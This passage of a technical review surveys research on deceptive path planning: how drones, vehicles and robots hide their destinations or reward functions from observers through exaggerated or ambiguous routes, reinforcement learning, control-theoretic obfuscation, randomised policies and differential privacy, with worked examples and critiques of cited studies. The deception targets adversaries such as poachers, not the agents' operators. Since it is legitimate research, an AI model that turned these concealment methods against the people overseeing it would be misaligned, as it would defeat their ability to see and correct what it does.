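| Up 4, right 4 | 8 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Left 1, up 4, right 5 | 10 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
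| Left 3, up 4, right 7 | 14 | 8.3 | 22.3 |

Flying up the centre line lowers the ambiguity cost. Going left lowers the exaggeration cost, but most of the reduction comes from the first column. Going three columns left instead of one adds four steps and lowers the cost by only 0.6.

The ambiguity cost has a flaw, which is that the centre line is free. A drone that flew up and down it 50 times before turning right would have the same total cost, 5.4, as one that flew up it once. Savas and colleagues therefore solve a second linear program. It keeps the same constraints, adds the requirement that the total deception cost must equal the minimum that the first program found, and minimises the total number of steps:

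minimise Σ x(s, a), subject to Σ g(s) · x(s, a) = v* and the constraints above

Here v* is the minimum from the first program. On the grid, this leaves only the eight-step route.

### When the observer expects random behaviour

The parameter α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects, and so determines how much the agent must change its path to mislead the observer. Savas and colleagues tried a range of values on a small grid with obstacles. When α was low, the agent only had to avoid the cells on a shortest route to its true goal, because the observer took any departure from those routes as strong evidence against that goal. As α rose, the agent had to move closer to the decoy to have the same effect.

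At α = 20 and above, the agent stopped deceiving and took a shortest path. The observer then expects random movement, so its beliefs stay at their starting values. The agent can't mislead it, but also has little need to. If all the goals were equally likely at first, the exaggeration cost is 1 in every state, so the lowest-cost path is the shortest. The ambiguity cost is 0 in every state, so all paths tie in the first program and the second picks the shortest.

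The planner limits probabilities as well as costs, so it can also handle a deadline, as Savas and colleagues showed with travel times on Manhattan streets.

### Do these paths deceive people?

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw paths for a simple robot that had to reach one of several goals without revealing which one. In the main scenarios, 67% of the volunteers' paths exaggerated the movement towards another goal. Another 14% switched back and forth between goals, 7% went directly to the wrong goal before the right one, and about 5% stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. These figures are rough because there were only six volunteers, but the preference for exaggeration is clear.

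The volunteers also thought about speed, which step-by-step grid models leave out. Most wanted the robot to dart to its goal at the end, before an observer could react. Others suggested moving slowly, as if lost, because people who know where they are going usually walk quickly.

Dragan and colleagues then had the robot plan its own paths. Their program uses gradient descent, starting with the direct path and repeatedly making small changes that lower the probability an observer would assign to the true goal. It stops when no small change helps, even if a very different path would be better. Exaggerated paths deceived human observers more than switching or ambiguous ones did, and the program did almost as well as the animator. However, the most effective strategy for a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same people repeatedly.

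Savas and colleagues compared their linear program with this gradient method, with going to a decoy first, and with the shortest path, testing only exaggerated paths. In their first study, 320 people each saw part of one path on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and two goals, then guessed the agent's goal and rated their confidence. The linear program produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the gradient method, which revealed the goal after about a quarter of the path. Going to the decoy first also did better than the shortest path and the gradient method, and Savas and colleagues report no advantage for the linear program over it. The statistics printed for this study fit an analysis of 240 people and three methods, not 320 and four, so they may leave out one group or come from the second study.

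The second study had four goals and 240 participants, and left out the shortest path as a separate method. Participants also named the goal they thought second most likely. The results for the linear program were mixed:

| Measure | Against decoy first | Against gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first guess | Better | No significant difference |
| Confidence in a wrong guess | Better | No significant difference |
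| True goal in neither of the two guesses | Better | Better |

The advantage over going to the decoy first means little here, because the decoy that this strategy chose lay on the shortest path to the true goal, so the agent was in effect heading straight for its true goal. Neither study included Masters and Sardina's strategy of excluding truthful locations, which was the most efficient of their fully deceptive options. The studies show that a planner that considers the whole map can deceive people where small adjustments to a direct path fail. But when the measure was only whether people guessed the right goal, the linear program did not always do better than gradient descent.

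### The ambiguity model

The methods above need a complete map, and Savas and colleagues' program also needs the probability of every result of every action. An agent using reinforcement learning instead learns from the rewards it receives while trying actions. Liu and colleagues used this approach in their ambiguity model, which needs only the Q-values for each candidate reward function, not a model of the environment.

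At each step, the agent considers the actions that make progress towards its true goal. For each one, it predicts what the observer would believe afterwards and calculates the entropy of that belief:

H = −Σ P(r | path) · log₂ P(r | path)

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty, from 1 bit when two goals are equally likely to 0 when the observer is certain. The agent takes the action that leaves entropy highest. (The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper selects the lowest, contrary to the paper's description. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) gives the corrected version.) At the start of the grid, flying up leaves the entropy at 1 bit and flying right reduces it to 0.53. The drone does not consider flying left because that makes no progress towards A. It therefore flies up four times and then turns right, the same route that the linear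 program chose for ambiguity.

An agent that tries to keep several decoys plausible at once can zigzag. The model therefore drops a decoy from the calculation once the agent is clearly moving away from it, and restores the decoy if it becomes plausible again.

Liu and colleagues also tried an irrationality model, which rewards the agent for actions that make no sense for any of the candidate goals. To compare the two models, they subtracted the observer's belief in the true goal from its belief in the likeliest decoy at each step, then averaged the result over the path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and two versions of the irrationality model −0.13 and −0.01. These negative scores mean that, on average, the observer still thought the true goal likelier than any decoy, even when the agent was deceptive. The ambiguity model's improvement over the honest agent was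 small and barely statistically significant. The most irrational agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

The results with people were similar. The models deceived participants more when there were five possible goals than when there were three. With three goals and 75% of the path visible, participants identified the ambiguity model's goal slightly more often than the honest agent's, by less than 3%.

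### Learning without a map

Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity model failed when the agent had to learn its Q-values by trial and error. The model trains a separate honest agent for each candidate goal, and each mostly explores the routes towards its own goal. A deceptive path runs between those routes, through places that none of the honest agents has explored much. On the grid, for example, an agent trained to reach A might settle on flying right first, and one trained to reach B on flying left first. Neither would then learn much about the centre line, where the deceptive drone most needs accurate Q-values.

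The deceptive exploration ambiguity model trains the agents for all the goals together and uses the deceptive policy to choose actions during training. The agents therefore explore the places along the final path, and each one learns from every step. Early in training, the system also chooses actions fairly randomly, because a few inaccurate Q-values could otherwise steer it towards one goal before it has learned about the others.

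On 40 map settings with three or five goals, the new model's paths were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest path, compared with 1.6 times for the original model trained in the same way. The new model was about as deceptive as a version of the original that had a full map. It settled on a consistent path after about 70% of its training, which lasted 2.4 to 3 million steps, while the original never did. In some tests the original looked more deceptive, but only because it sometimes failed to reach its goal. An agent that keeps wandering reveals very little about its goal, so an observer's low belief in the true goal shows good deception only if the agent also gets there.

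Lewis and Miller also tested whether the deception was useful by having a pirate try to reach the agent's destination before the agent did. The pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and the new model in 54.0%. The gain was modest, partly because some detours lowered the pirate's belief in the true goal without changing which goal it headed for, so they delayed only the agent.

An agent trained in this way still has to be retrained for every new map. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained policies that work on maps not used in training. A graph neural network processes a map as a set of places and the connections between them, so it can handle maps of different sizes. At each step, the network receives the part of the map within a few steps of the agent, the distances to the true goal and the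 decoy, and the time left. The agent earns a deception bonus for each new place it visits, but loses all its bonuses if it misses the deadline.

Savas and colleagues' ambiguity cost worked poorly as a bonus, so Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with one based on distance. For a decoy G and true goal A, it is

1 − |d(s, G) − d(s, A)| / d(G, A)

On the grid, this bonus is 1 on the centre line and falls by 0.25 with each column to either side. The belief-based cost changes much less evenly. With α = 1, it reaches three-quarters of its maximum one column from the centre line and rises little after that. If a learning agent were several columns away, moving a column closer would hardly change the belief-based cost, but would clearly increase the distance-based bonus.

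After training on only six small grids, the largest 16 × 16, the policies found deceptive paths on larger grids and through a simulated forest with no grid. The operator controls the amount of deception by setting the deadline. With no spare time, the agent takes the shortest path, and with 30, 60 or 90 extra steps it takes larger and larger detours. Extra time was less useful for ambiguity, where the agent eventually just added small bends to its path to arrive exactly on time.

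These results show that the policies transfer to new maps, but they don't show how well the policies deceive. Fatemi and colleagues chose the start and goal positions in their main examples to show the method at its best, used a single decoy throughout, and did not test the paths on people. More recent work studies harder settings. In 2026, *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* addressed planning for several agents at once, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* found that the ambiguity model becomes less effective when the observer can learn from earlier encounters.

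### Deception in tasks other than travel

An agent that stacks blocks or delivers packages can also disguise its goal. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) presents twelve ways to do so. Some use landmarks, the steps that a goal requires. For example, the agent can complete the landmarks of the decoy goal most similar to its true goal before it pursues the true one. Others first bring the agent to a situation from which several goals are about equally easy to reach.

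Price and colleagues define deception more strictly than Masters and Sardina. An action counts as deceptive only if no optimal plan from the agent's current state to its true goal starts with that action. Under this definition, the drone that flies up the centre line never deceives the observer, because flying up is always an efficient way to approach A. The drone that steps left deceives the observer only once in ten steps, because every later step is efficient from its position at the time.

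They reason that an observer who still considers the true goal possible has not been deceived. But this definition doesn't count hiding as deception, and hiding can be safer. Price and colleagues describe a planner by Kulkarni and colleagues that follows the same plan whichever goal is real, and departs from it only at the last possible moment. If the drone flew up the centre line whether it was going to A or B, even an observer who knew its method would learn nothing from the first four steps. If the drone always exaggerated instead, an observer who knew this would take a step to the left as evidence for A.

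Price and colleagues tested their methods against two automated goal recognisers, with ten problems in each of three domains. In the package-delivery problems, optimal plans had an average cost of 13.7, and one recogniser failed to rank the true goal first for 44% of the plan. Completing the most similar decoy first raised this to 90%, but it also raised the cost to 22.3. One of the lower-cost methods, which passed through a state between the true goal and the decoy nearest the start, reached 69% at a cost of 16.0. In all three domains, higher-cost plans tended to be more deceptive.

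## What does hiding a destination cost in time, control and cooperation?

A detour takes time, which an agent with a deadline may not have. Savas and colleagues tested this on a map of Manhattan's roads, using the linear program from the previous section. Because traffic speeds vary, they used speed data from Uber to give each stretch of road a range of possible travel times, each with a probability. Each state in the model combines a place with the time since departure, counted in half-minutes, so the planner can calculate how likely a route is to meet a deadline.

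The agent had one true goal and one decoy, and had to reach the true goal on time with a probability of at least 0.8. With a 30-minute limit, it took a shortest route and made no attempt to deceive. With a 40-minute limit, it crossed to the other side of the road network and headed for the decoy before turning towards the true goal.

When travel times are uncertain, an agent has less time for deception than the average trip suggests. Suppose the direct trip takes 25 minutes on average, and 80% of trips finish within 29 minutes. If the agent must arrive within 30 minutes on 80% of trips, it has about one minute for deception instead of five. It would have even less if it had to be on time for 95% of trips.

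Savas and colleagues tried only two time limits and one pair of goals, so their study does not show how much deception a limit of, say, 35 minutes would allow. Their observer also doesn't take the deadline into account. An adversary who knew the agent had only 30 minutes could safely assume its route was honest.

Agents that work together can share their spare time. In one simulation in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, two agents share 1,500 steps and can use 450 of them for detours. They made similar detours when movement counted equally for both, but when one agent's movement counted four times as much, the other made the larger detour. The paper shows sample paths for these teams but does not measure whether the paths would deceive an observer.

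Planning for a team also takes more computation. If an agent has four possible moves at each step, a planner looking three steps ahead has 4³ = 64 sequences to consider. Two agents have 64² = 4,096 joint sequences, and four have almost 17 million. A planner can skip unpromising sequences, but it may then miss the best plan.

### Staying close to a planned path

The agents described so far have mostly moved exactly as planned. Wind and uneven ground push a real vehicle off course, so it needs a controller to keep steering it back, and these corrections can reveal its goal.

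In *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) model an observer who assumes that a vehicle heads straight for its goal and slows down in proportion to the distance left. Without disturbances, two speed measurements would be enough to locate the goal. For example, a vehicle that slows from 5 to 4 metres per second over 10 metres loses 0.1 metres per second with every metre, so its goal must be another 40 metres ahead.

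The observer uses a particle filter to cope with disturbances and measurement errors. It starts with 1,200 random guesses, each with a goal position, a goal size and an arrival time. It predicts how the vehicle would move under each guess and gives more weight to guesses whose predictions better match the measured positions. From time to time, it replaces the worst guesses with copies of the best ones and a few new random ones.

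In 100 simulated trips with planned arrival times of at least 20 seconds, the observer worked out the goal after 3.3 seconds on average. Its final estimate of the goal's position was about 0.2 metres off. These conditions favoured the observer because, apart from the disturbances, the vehicle moved just as the observer assumed.

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, designed a controller to delay this inference. Their vehicle can move in any direction at any speed:

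actual velocity = commanded velocity + disturbance

The disturbance can be no larger than a known limit, d. The vehicle also has a reference path, which runs straight from the start to the goal at constant speed. At every time t, it must stay within a distance ϱ(t) of the point it should have reached:

‖x(t) − x_ref(t)‖ ≤ ϱ(t)

This allowance grows during the trip, reaching the goal's radius at the arrival time. In the simulations, the radius is 5 metres and the trip is about 53 metres long, so the vehicle has little room for the large detours described in the previous section.

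The controller also has to keep the observer's error above a threshold. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true goal and the observer's estimate, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Wang and colleagues call this quantity "information leakage", although a high value means the observer has learned little.

Each of the observer's guesses comes with an estimate of where the vehicle is. The controller finds the centre of the smallest circle that contains all these estimated positions. A vehicle at this point doesn't fit any of the guesses very badly, so its position gives the observer little reason to prefer one guess to another. The controller then aims for a point between this centre and the reference path:

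next target = μ · centre + (1 − μ) · next point on the reference path

When μ is 0, the vehicle makes no attempt to hide its goal. The limit on tracking error sets a maximum for μ:

μ ≤ (ϱ − d · Δt) / (distance from the reference point to the centre)

Here Δt is the time between updates. Suppose the vehicle may stray up to 3 metres, a disturbance can push it 0.05 metres between updates, and the centre is 10 metres from the reference point. Then μ can be at most 2.95/10, or about 0.3.

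Hiding the goal sets a minimum for μ. Let A be the most that the observer's error could fall in one update if the vehicle steered for the centre, and B the most that following the reference path could add to this. Let R be the most that the error could fall when the observer replaces its guesses. If the error starts at least β above the threshold, it stays above the threshold as long as

A + (1 − μ) · B + R < β, which means that μ > (A + B + R − β) / B

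The paper prints μA in place of A, but its proof gives A, and this correction makes hiding harder. Suppose β = 15, B = 10 and R = 3. If A = 4, μ must be above 0.2, so 0.25 satisfies both requirements. If A = 6, μ must be above 0.4, so no value satisfies both, and the vehicle must either stray too far from its path or reveal too much.

A larger tracking allowance can resolve the conflict. Wang and colleagues do not prove that hiding always fails when the allowance is small. Whether it does depends on how fast the particle filter converges on the goal, which they leave to future work.

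The guarantee also covers only one update at a time, holds only with a chosen probability, and requires the error to start at least β above the threshold. One update can use up part of that margin, so the guarantee may not apply to the next, and the simulated trip has 750 updates.

The simulations compared two policies for moments when the requirements conflict. These are the average shares of the 75-second trip during which each policy broke each requirement:

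| Policy | Observer's error too low | Vehicle too far from its path |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding first | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Tracking first | 8.2% | 0% |

Putting hiding first reduced the share of time the goal was exposed by only about one percentage point, so in this setting the vehicle gained little by leaving its permitted area. In the one pair of trips that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the hiding-first policy left the goal exposed for 6.5% of the time, which they wrongly count as meeting a 5% target. They give no exposure figures for a vehicle that doesn't try to hide its goal, so it is unclear how much either policy helps. Even 5 seconds of exposure may be too much, because an adversary who learns the goal in that time can record it.

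The biggest limitation is that the controller needs the adversary's current guesses, both to find the centre of the circle and to calculate the adversary's error. Wang and colleagues state that they do not address how a real agent would get or check this information. The agent could run its own copy of the particle filter, but the copy would start from different random guesses and would not include the adversary's measurement errors. If the adversary used a different kind of filter, its guesses could be quite different from the copy's.

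### Friendly and hostile observers

Deceptive movement can also confuse the agent's allies. For example, a patrol that misleads poachers might also mislead a second team of rangers who need to meet it. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) look for plans that inform a friend and confuse an adversary at the same time.

In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The friend has barcode records that show which factory each package came from, while the adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair the truck has, but the adversary still has to consider all six.

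A plan's score is the number of goals the adversary considers possible minus the number the friend considers possible, divided by one less than the total number of goals. The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 and the second scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1. In tests on three standard planning domains with five candidate goals, average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36, so the adversary was left with only about 1 to 1.5 more possible goals than the friend on average.

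Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, study robots whose observers can see different parts of an area. They measure how readable a path is by its legibility:

legibility = Σ P(true goal | path seen by time t) · (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

The factor T − t, where T is the length of the trip, gives more weight to early recognition. If an observer gives the true goal a probability of 0 for the first half of the trip and 1 for the second half, the score is only 0.25.

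Each observer has a weight M between −1 for the most hostile and 1 for the friendliest. The aim is to find the path that maximises

Σ_friendly M · legibility + Σ_hostile |M| · (1 − legibility)

where each observer's score covers only the part of the path that it can see. The robot can then make its goal clear where only the friend is watching. Where the adversary is watching, it can head for a decoy, or it can stay out of the adversary's view altogether.

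Their planner starts with a straight line, tries random variations and moves the path towards the better ones. These are some of the resulting legibility scores:

| What the observers see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping areas | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of hostile view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly area (weight 1) inside hostile area (weight −0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
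| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile area (weight −1) inside friendly area (weight 0.25) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the areas only partly overlapped, the robot became easier for the friend to read and harder for the adversary. When one area lay inside the other, legibility fell by about as much for the friend as for the adversary. With the friendly area inside the hostile one, the decoy path served the planner's own aim less well than the straight line, scoring 0.54 on the formula above against 0.57. The planner does not use that formula directly but rewards the robot for making the adversary believe in the decoy, which may explain the poor choice.

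The score of 0 for staying out of view is also misleading, because it assumes that an observer who sees nothing gives the true goal a probability of 0. With three equally likely goals, that observer could still guess correctly a third of the time, so the decoy path, with a score of 0.294, might conceal the goal better. An adversary who expected the robot to pass by could also learn something from its absence.

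One path cannot serve both observers if they see the same things and interpret them in the same way. Their beliefs are then identical, so the path has the same legibility, L, for both. If the friend's weight is F and the size of the adversary's weight is H, the total score is

F · L + H · (1 − L) = H + (F − H) · L

If F is larger, the best path is the clearest one, and the adversary learns as much as the friend. If H is larger, the best path is the least clear one, and it confuses the friend as much as the adversary. If F and H are equal, every path has the same score.

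The ally therefore needs information that the adversary lacks, such as a different view or the barcode records. Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest agreeing on signals in advance. For example, a drone's first step to the left could mean that it will end up on the right. But an operator who can safely share a code can often just tell the ally the destination. A code is more useful when the agent chooses its destination after its last chance to communicate securely.

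The planner must also track each observer's beliefs separately. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, train agents for games such as Avalon, in which players have secret roles and must work out who is on their side. Their agent learns how its actions change the other players' beliefs about its role and which beliefs lead to higher rewards, so it can learn when to reveal its role and when to hide it. In the simpler version, the agent assumes that everyone sees what it sees, so it treats all the other players as a single observer. To treat allies and opponents differently, it has to estimate what each player sees.

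That estimate may be hard to make outside a game. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly what area each observer can see and whether that observer is a friend or an adversary. They also assume that the observers stay still and do not talk to each other, and that there are no obstacles. If an adversary could tap into the friend's camera, the robot could no longer inform the friend without also informing the adversary.

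## Does random behaviour or differential privacy conceal a reward function?

A detour can hide an agent's destination on a single trip. An agent that works in the same area for months has a harder problem, because an observer can record many runs and use them to estimate its whole reward function. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two ways that don't require a model of the observer: making the agent's choices more random, or adding noise to its rewards before it plans.

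### Randomising the policy

Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, consider drones that patrol a region in a humanitarian crisis. An attacker who can predict a drone's route can avoid it, so the drone should be unpredictable, but a drone that flies completely at random does its job badly. Their method finds the most random policy whose return stays above a floor:

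maximise H(x) = −Σ x(s, a) · ln π(a | s)

subject to Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ E_min and the usual flow constraints

Here x is the occupancy measure, π is the policy that follows from it, and E_min is the lowest return the operator will accept. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's action is in each state and gives more weight to the states it visits most.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems with 28 to 40 states. An operator who accepted half of the maximum return could use the most random policy possible, with an entropy of 8.89. At an entropy of 8, an attacker who knew the policy needed about nine yes-or-no observations on average to work out what the agent was doing.

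These results are about predicting actions. Paruchuri and colleagues assume the attacker already knows the policy, and do not claim that randomness hides the reward function. Chirra and colleagues, including Paruchuri, later proved that randomness does not hide it.

### An example with three sites

Suppose a drone leaves its base every morning and spends the day at the waterhole, the meadow or the ridge. A day at these sites is worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to the rangers. This is an MDP with one state and three actions. The most random policy for any given floor chooses each site with a probability proportional to exp(λ · reward), where a higher floor means a higher λ. If the rangers want an average of about 0.8 a day, λ is 1, and the probability of choosing the waterhole is

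e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.9 + e⁰) ≈ 0.44

The meadow's probability is 0.40 and the ridge's is 0.16. A poacher who has counted enough flights to know these probabilities can undo the calculation by taking logarithms:

ln(0.44 / 0.16) ≈ 1.0 and ln(0.40 / 0.16) ≈ 0.9

These are the rewards for the waterhole and the meadow, measured from the ridge's reward of 0.

Making the drone more random does not solve the problem. If the rangers accept an average reward of 0.73, λ falls to 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24. The poacher now infers rewards of 0.5, 0.45 and 0, which are half the true ones, but can still rank the sites correctly and see that the meadow is almost as valuable as the waterhole.

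### Why the leak is general

The same thing happens in problems with many states:

1. Replace the floor with a price. For some λ > 0, the most random policy that meets the floor is also the policy that maximises H(x) + λ · Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a). The agent therefore behaves as if it valued randomness for its own sake and had the reward function λr.
2. Write down how such an agent acts. If V(s) is the value to it of being in state s, and s′ is the next state, its policy satisfies ln π(a | s) = λr(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s).
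3. Add the observer. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a reward function r̃ that would make an agent of this kind behave as observed. Its answer satisfies the same equation, ln π(a | s) = r̃(s, a) + γ · E[Ṽ(s′)] − Ṽ(s), where Ṽ is the value under r̃.
4. Set the two right-hand sides equal. With Φ = V − Ṽ, this gives r̃(s, a) = λr(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).
5. Add up the discounted rewards over a whole run. Each Φ term cancels with the one from the next step, except at the start. The return under r̃ is therefore λ times the true return, minus the average of Φ at the start.

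The last term is the same for every policy, and λ is positive, so r̃ ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function. By Chirra and colleagues' grading, r̃ is the best reward function an observer can recover.

For the last two steps, Chirra and colleagues rely on a theorem from Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The theorem shows that this kind of IRL recovers the right ranking even if the observer is wrong about how much the agent values randomness, so the poacher doesn't need to know λ or the rangers' floor.

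The first step requires the floor to be above the return of a uniformly random policy and below the maximum return. It also requires H to be concave, which means that blending two occupancy measures never gives less entropy than the average of their entropies. H as defined above is concave, as a proof cited by Chirra and colleagues shows. Paruchuri and colleagues had earlier written that H is not concave, but their objection applies to another measure they considered, which sums the states' entropies without weighting them by visits.

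The proof covers only the most random policy for a given return. Paruchuri and colleagues also offer a faster method that blends the best policy with a uniformly random one. For the same average of 0.8, it would send the drone to the waterhole on 63% of days and to each of the other sites on 18%. The poacher would identify the waterhole sooner but could not tell that the meadow was worth more than the ridge.

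A policy's entropy measures how unpredictable the agent is, not how much it reveals. If a drone flew the same circuit wherever the animals were, its policy would have zero entropy and reveal nothing about them. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) instead maximise the observer's remaining uncertainty about the secret.

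### How much the observer needs to see

The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact occupancy measure, which would take an unlimited record. With a limited one, randomness does buy time. This table shows roughly how many days the poacher would have to watch before the expected difference in visits to two sites was twice its standard error:

| Average reward per day | λ | Waterhole or ridge? | Waterhole or meadow? |
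|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 27 days | 1,900 days |
| 0.73 | 0.5 | 100 days | 8,400 days |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 2,400 days | 230,000 days |

The protection in the last row sacrifices a lot of performance, given that a drone choosing its site completely at random would average 0.63. In the first row, the poacher can rule out the ridge within a month but would need over five years to tell the two good sites apart. The poacher may not need to tell them apart, since he would find animals at either.

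The observer must also know how actions change the state and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate show that if the observer is wrong about either, IRL may not even identify the agent's best policy. They expect small errors to have a limited effect but leave the question open.

Chirra and colleagues tested how well an observer could recover the reward function from only ten recorded runs. They used a simulated company network, randomly generated MDPs and FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes. The observer used IQ-Learn, a variant of maximum causal entropy IRL that works well with little data. In all three settings, the best policy for the recovered reward function earned almost the maximum true return, even when the agent's floor was very low. Ten runs were enough for the observer to find the valuable states, though this doesn't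 show that it ranked every policy correctly.

Their theoretical bound for limited data doesn't explain this result. The number of runs it requires grows with the number of possible policies, and a problem with 28 states and two actions has about 270 million deterministic policies. *Learning to Attack* (2026) gives a more useful bound for a related attack, where the number of observations needed grows roughly in line with the number of parameters in the observer's model.

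Chirra and colleagues also gave an observer the exact occupancy measure, as the proof assumes. An EPIC distance of 0 would be a perfect result, and about 0.71 is no better than a random guess:

| Environment | Correlation with true reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| FrozenLake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| FrozenLake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
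| Four rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Company network | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The leak was severe in the small environments and much weaker in the larger grids. In the company network, the observer learned almost nothing about the numerical rewards. Chirra and colleagues do not explain this, but the proof describes an exact solution, which the software may not have reached. They report that their own remedy, an "anti-reward" that attracts the agent to unimportant places, did better than randomisation in every environment, but their figures show that it did worse in the company network.

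### Adding noise to the rewards

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to publish statistics from a database without revealing whether any one person's record was in it. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring inputs r and r′ and every set of outputs S,

P(M(r) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(r′) ∈ S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any output can be at most about 11% more likely with one input than with its neighbour. A positive δ allows a small departure from this limit.

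What differential privacy protects depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Two databases are usually neighbours if they differ in one person's record, but reward functions have no such natural unit. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as neighbours if they differ in a single entry by at most b.

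Their method adds random noise to every reward, then plans as if the noisy rewards were the real ones. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = (b / 2ε) · (q + √(q² + 2ε))

where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The guarantee extends to anything computed from the noisy rewards, including the policy, the agent's movements and whatever an observer infers from them. It therefore holds even against methods of inference that nobody has invented yet. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier used the same approach to protect an agent's knowledge of its environment, such as what a company knows about its market.

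In a team, each agent should add noise to its own rewards before sharing them, because adding it to the team's combined rewards takes far more noise. In a ten-agent example from Benvenuti and colleagues, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 2.5 to 66,174.

### Why the guarantee can hold while the priorities leak

Suppose the waterhole is worth 10, the meadow 5 and the ridge 0. The rangers use b = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.5. In 92% of cases, the waterhole still has the highest noisy reward, and the drone goes there every day. A poacher who follows it will usually find the rhinos.

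This doesn't break the differential privacy guarantee, which makes it hard to tell whether the reward at the waterhole is 10 or 9, but the poacher only wants to know whether it is higher than the reward at the ridge.

The rangers could protect larger differences by setting b = 10, which raises the standard deviation to about 25. The drone would then choose the waterhole with probability 42%, the meadow with 33% and the ridge with 25%. This hides the waterhole well, but the average reward falls to 5.8 a day, compared with 5 for choosing a site at random. The rangers would also have to draw the noise only once. If they drew new noise every morning, the poacher could count the visits to each site and learn how the sites rank, as with the randomised policy.

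Benvenuti and colleagues reply to the worry about narrow neighbourhoods by noting that reward functions that differ in several entries still get some protection, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of steps between them grows. With δ = 0, an output can be at most e^(kε) times as likely under one reward function as under another k steps away. For ten steps and ε = 1, that limit is about 22,000.

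They even recommend choosing rewards so that the agent's goals survive the noise. In one test, two agents had to meet in a corner of a 4 × 4 grid. When meeting was worth 50 and everything else −1, a strict budget of ε = 0.1 reduced their return by only 1.5% on average. They must usually have gone to the right corner, where anyone watching could see them. When meeting was worth only 5, the same budget cost them 108% of their return. (The paper gives b = 2 for this test, but its calculated probabilities that the goal survives the noise fit b = 1.)

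Noise can still help on a single trip. Benvenuti and colleagues simulated a fast vehicle that followed waypoints planned from noisy rewards until it was 80 km from its target. Without noise, an adversary worked out the target when the vehicle was 101.5 km away. With ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary worked it out. The adversary predicted the target from the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, and did not use IRL or learn from earlier trips.

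### The reward-reconstruction study

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested differential privacy against an observer who does use IRL. They made 24 FrozenLake maps, half 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10, and trained agents with eight combinations of a learning algorithm and a privacy technique. Some combinations added noise to the agent's estimates of each state's value, and others added it to the training of the agent's neural network. Two reward functions counted as neighbours if the Euclidean distance between them was at most 1.

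Prakash and colleagues used nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to 10 plus an unlimited budget that meant no privacy, and ran every combination ten times. The observer knew the map and the agent's full policy. It looked for the simplest reward function that made this policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They then measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards in four ways.

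The errors did not tend to grow as the privacy budget became stricter for any of the eight combinations, on either size of map. They should have grown if the noise had protected the rewards. Prakash and colleagues conclude that keeping the policy private does not keep the reward private.

However, the errors were also about the same without noise. The attack may have been too weak to recover much from any policy, in which case noise could not make it noticeably worse. The amounts of noise support this explanation. At the strictest budget, the noise for the neural-network methods had a standard deviation of 94,229, compared with 1 at a budget of 10. A network trained with that much noise could hardly have learned the rewards, yet the attack did no worse against it. On some maps the observer did pick out obstacles and rewarding areas, but the study does not show how much the private policies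 leaked.

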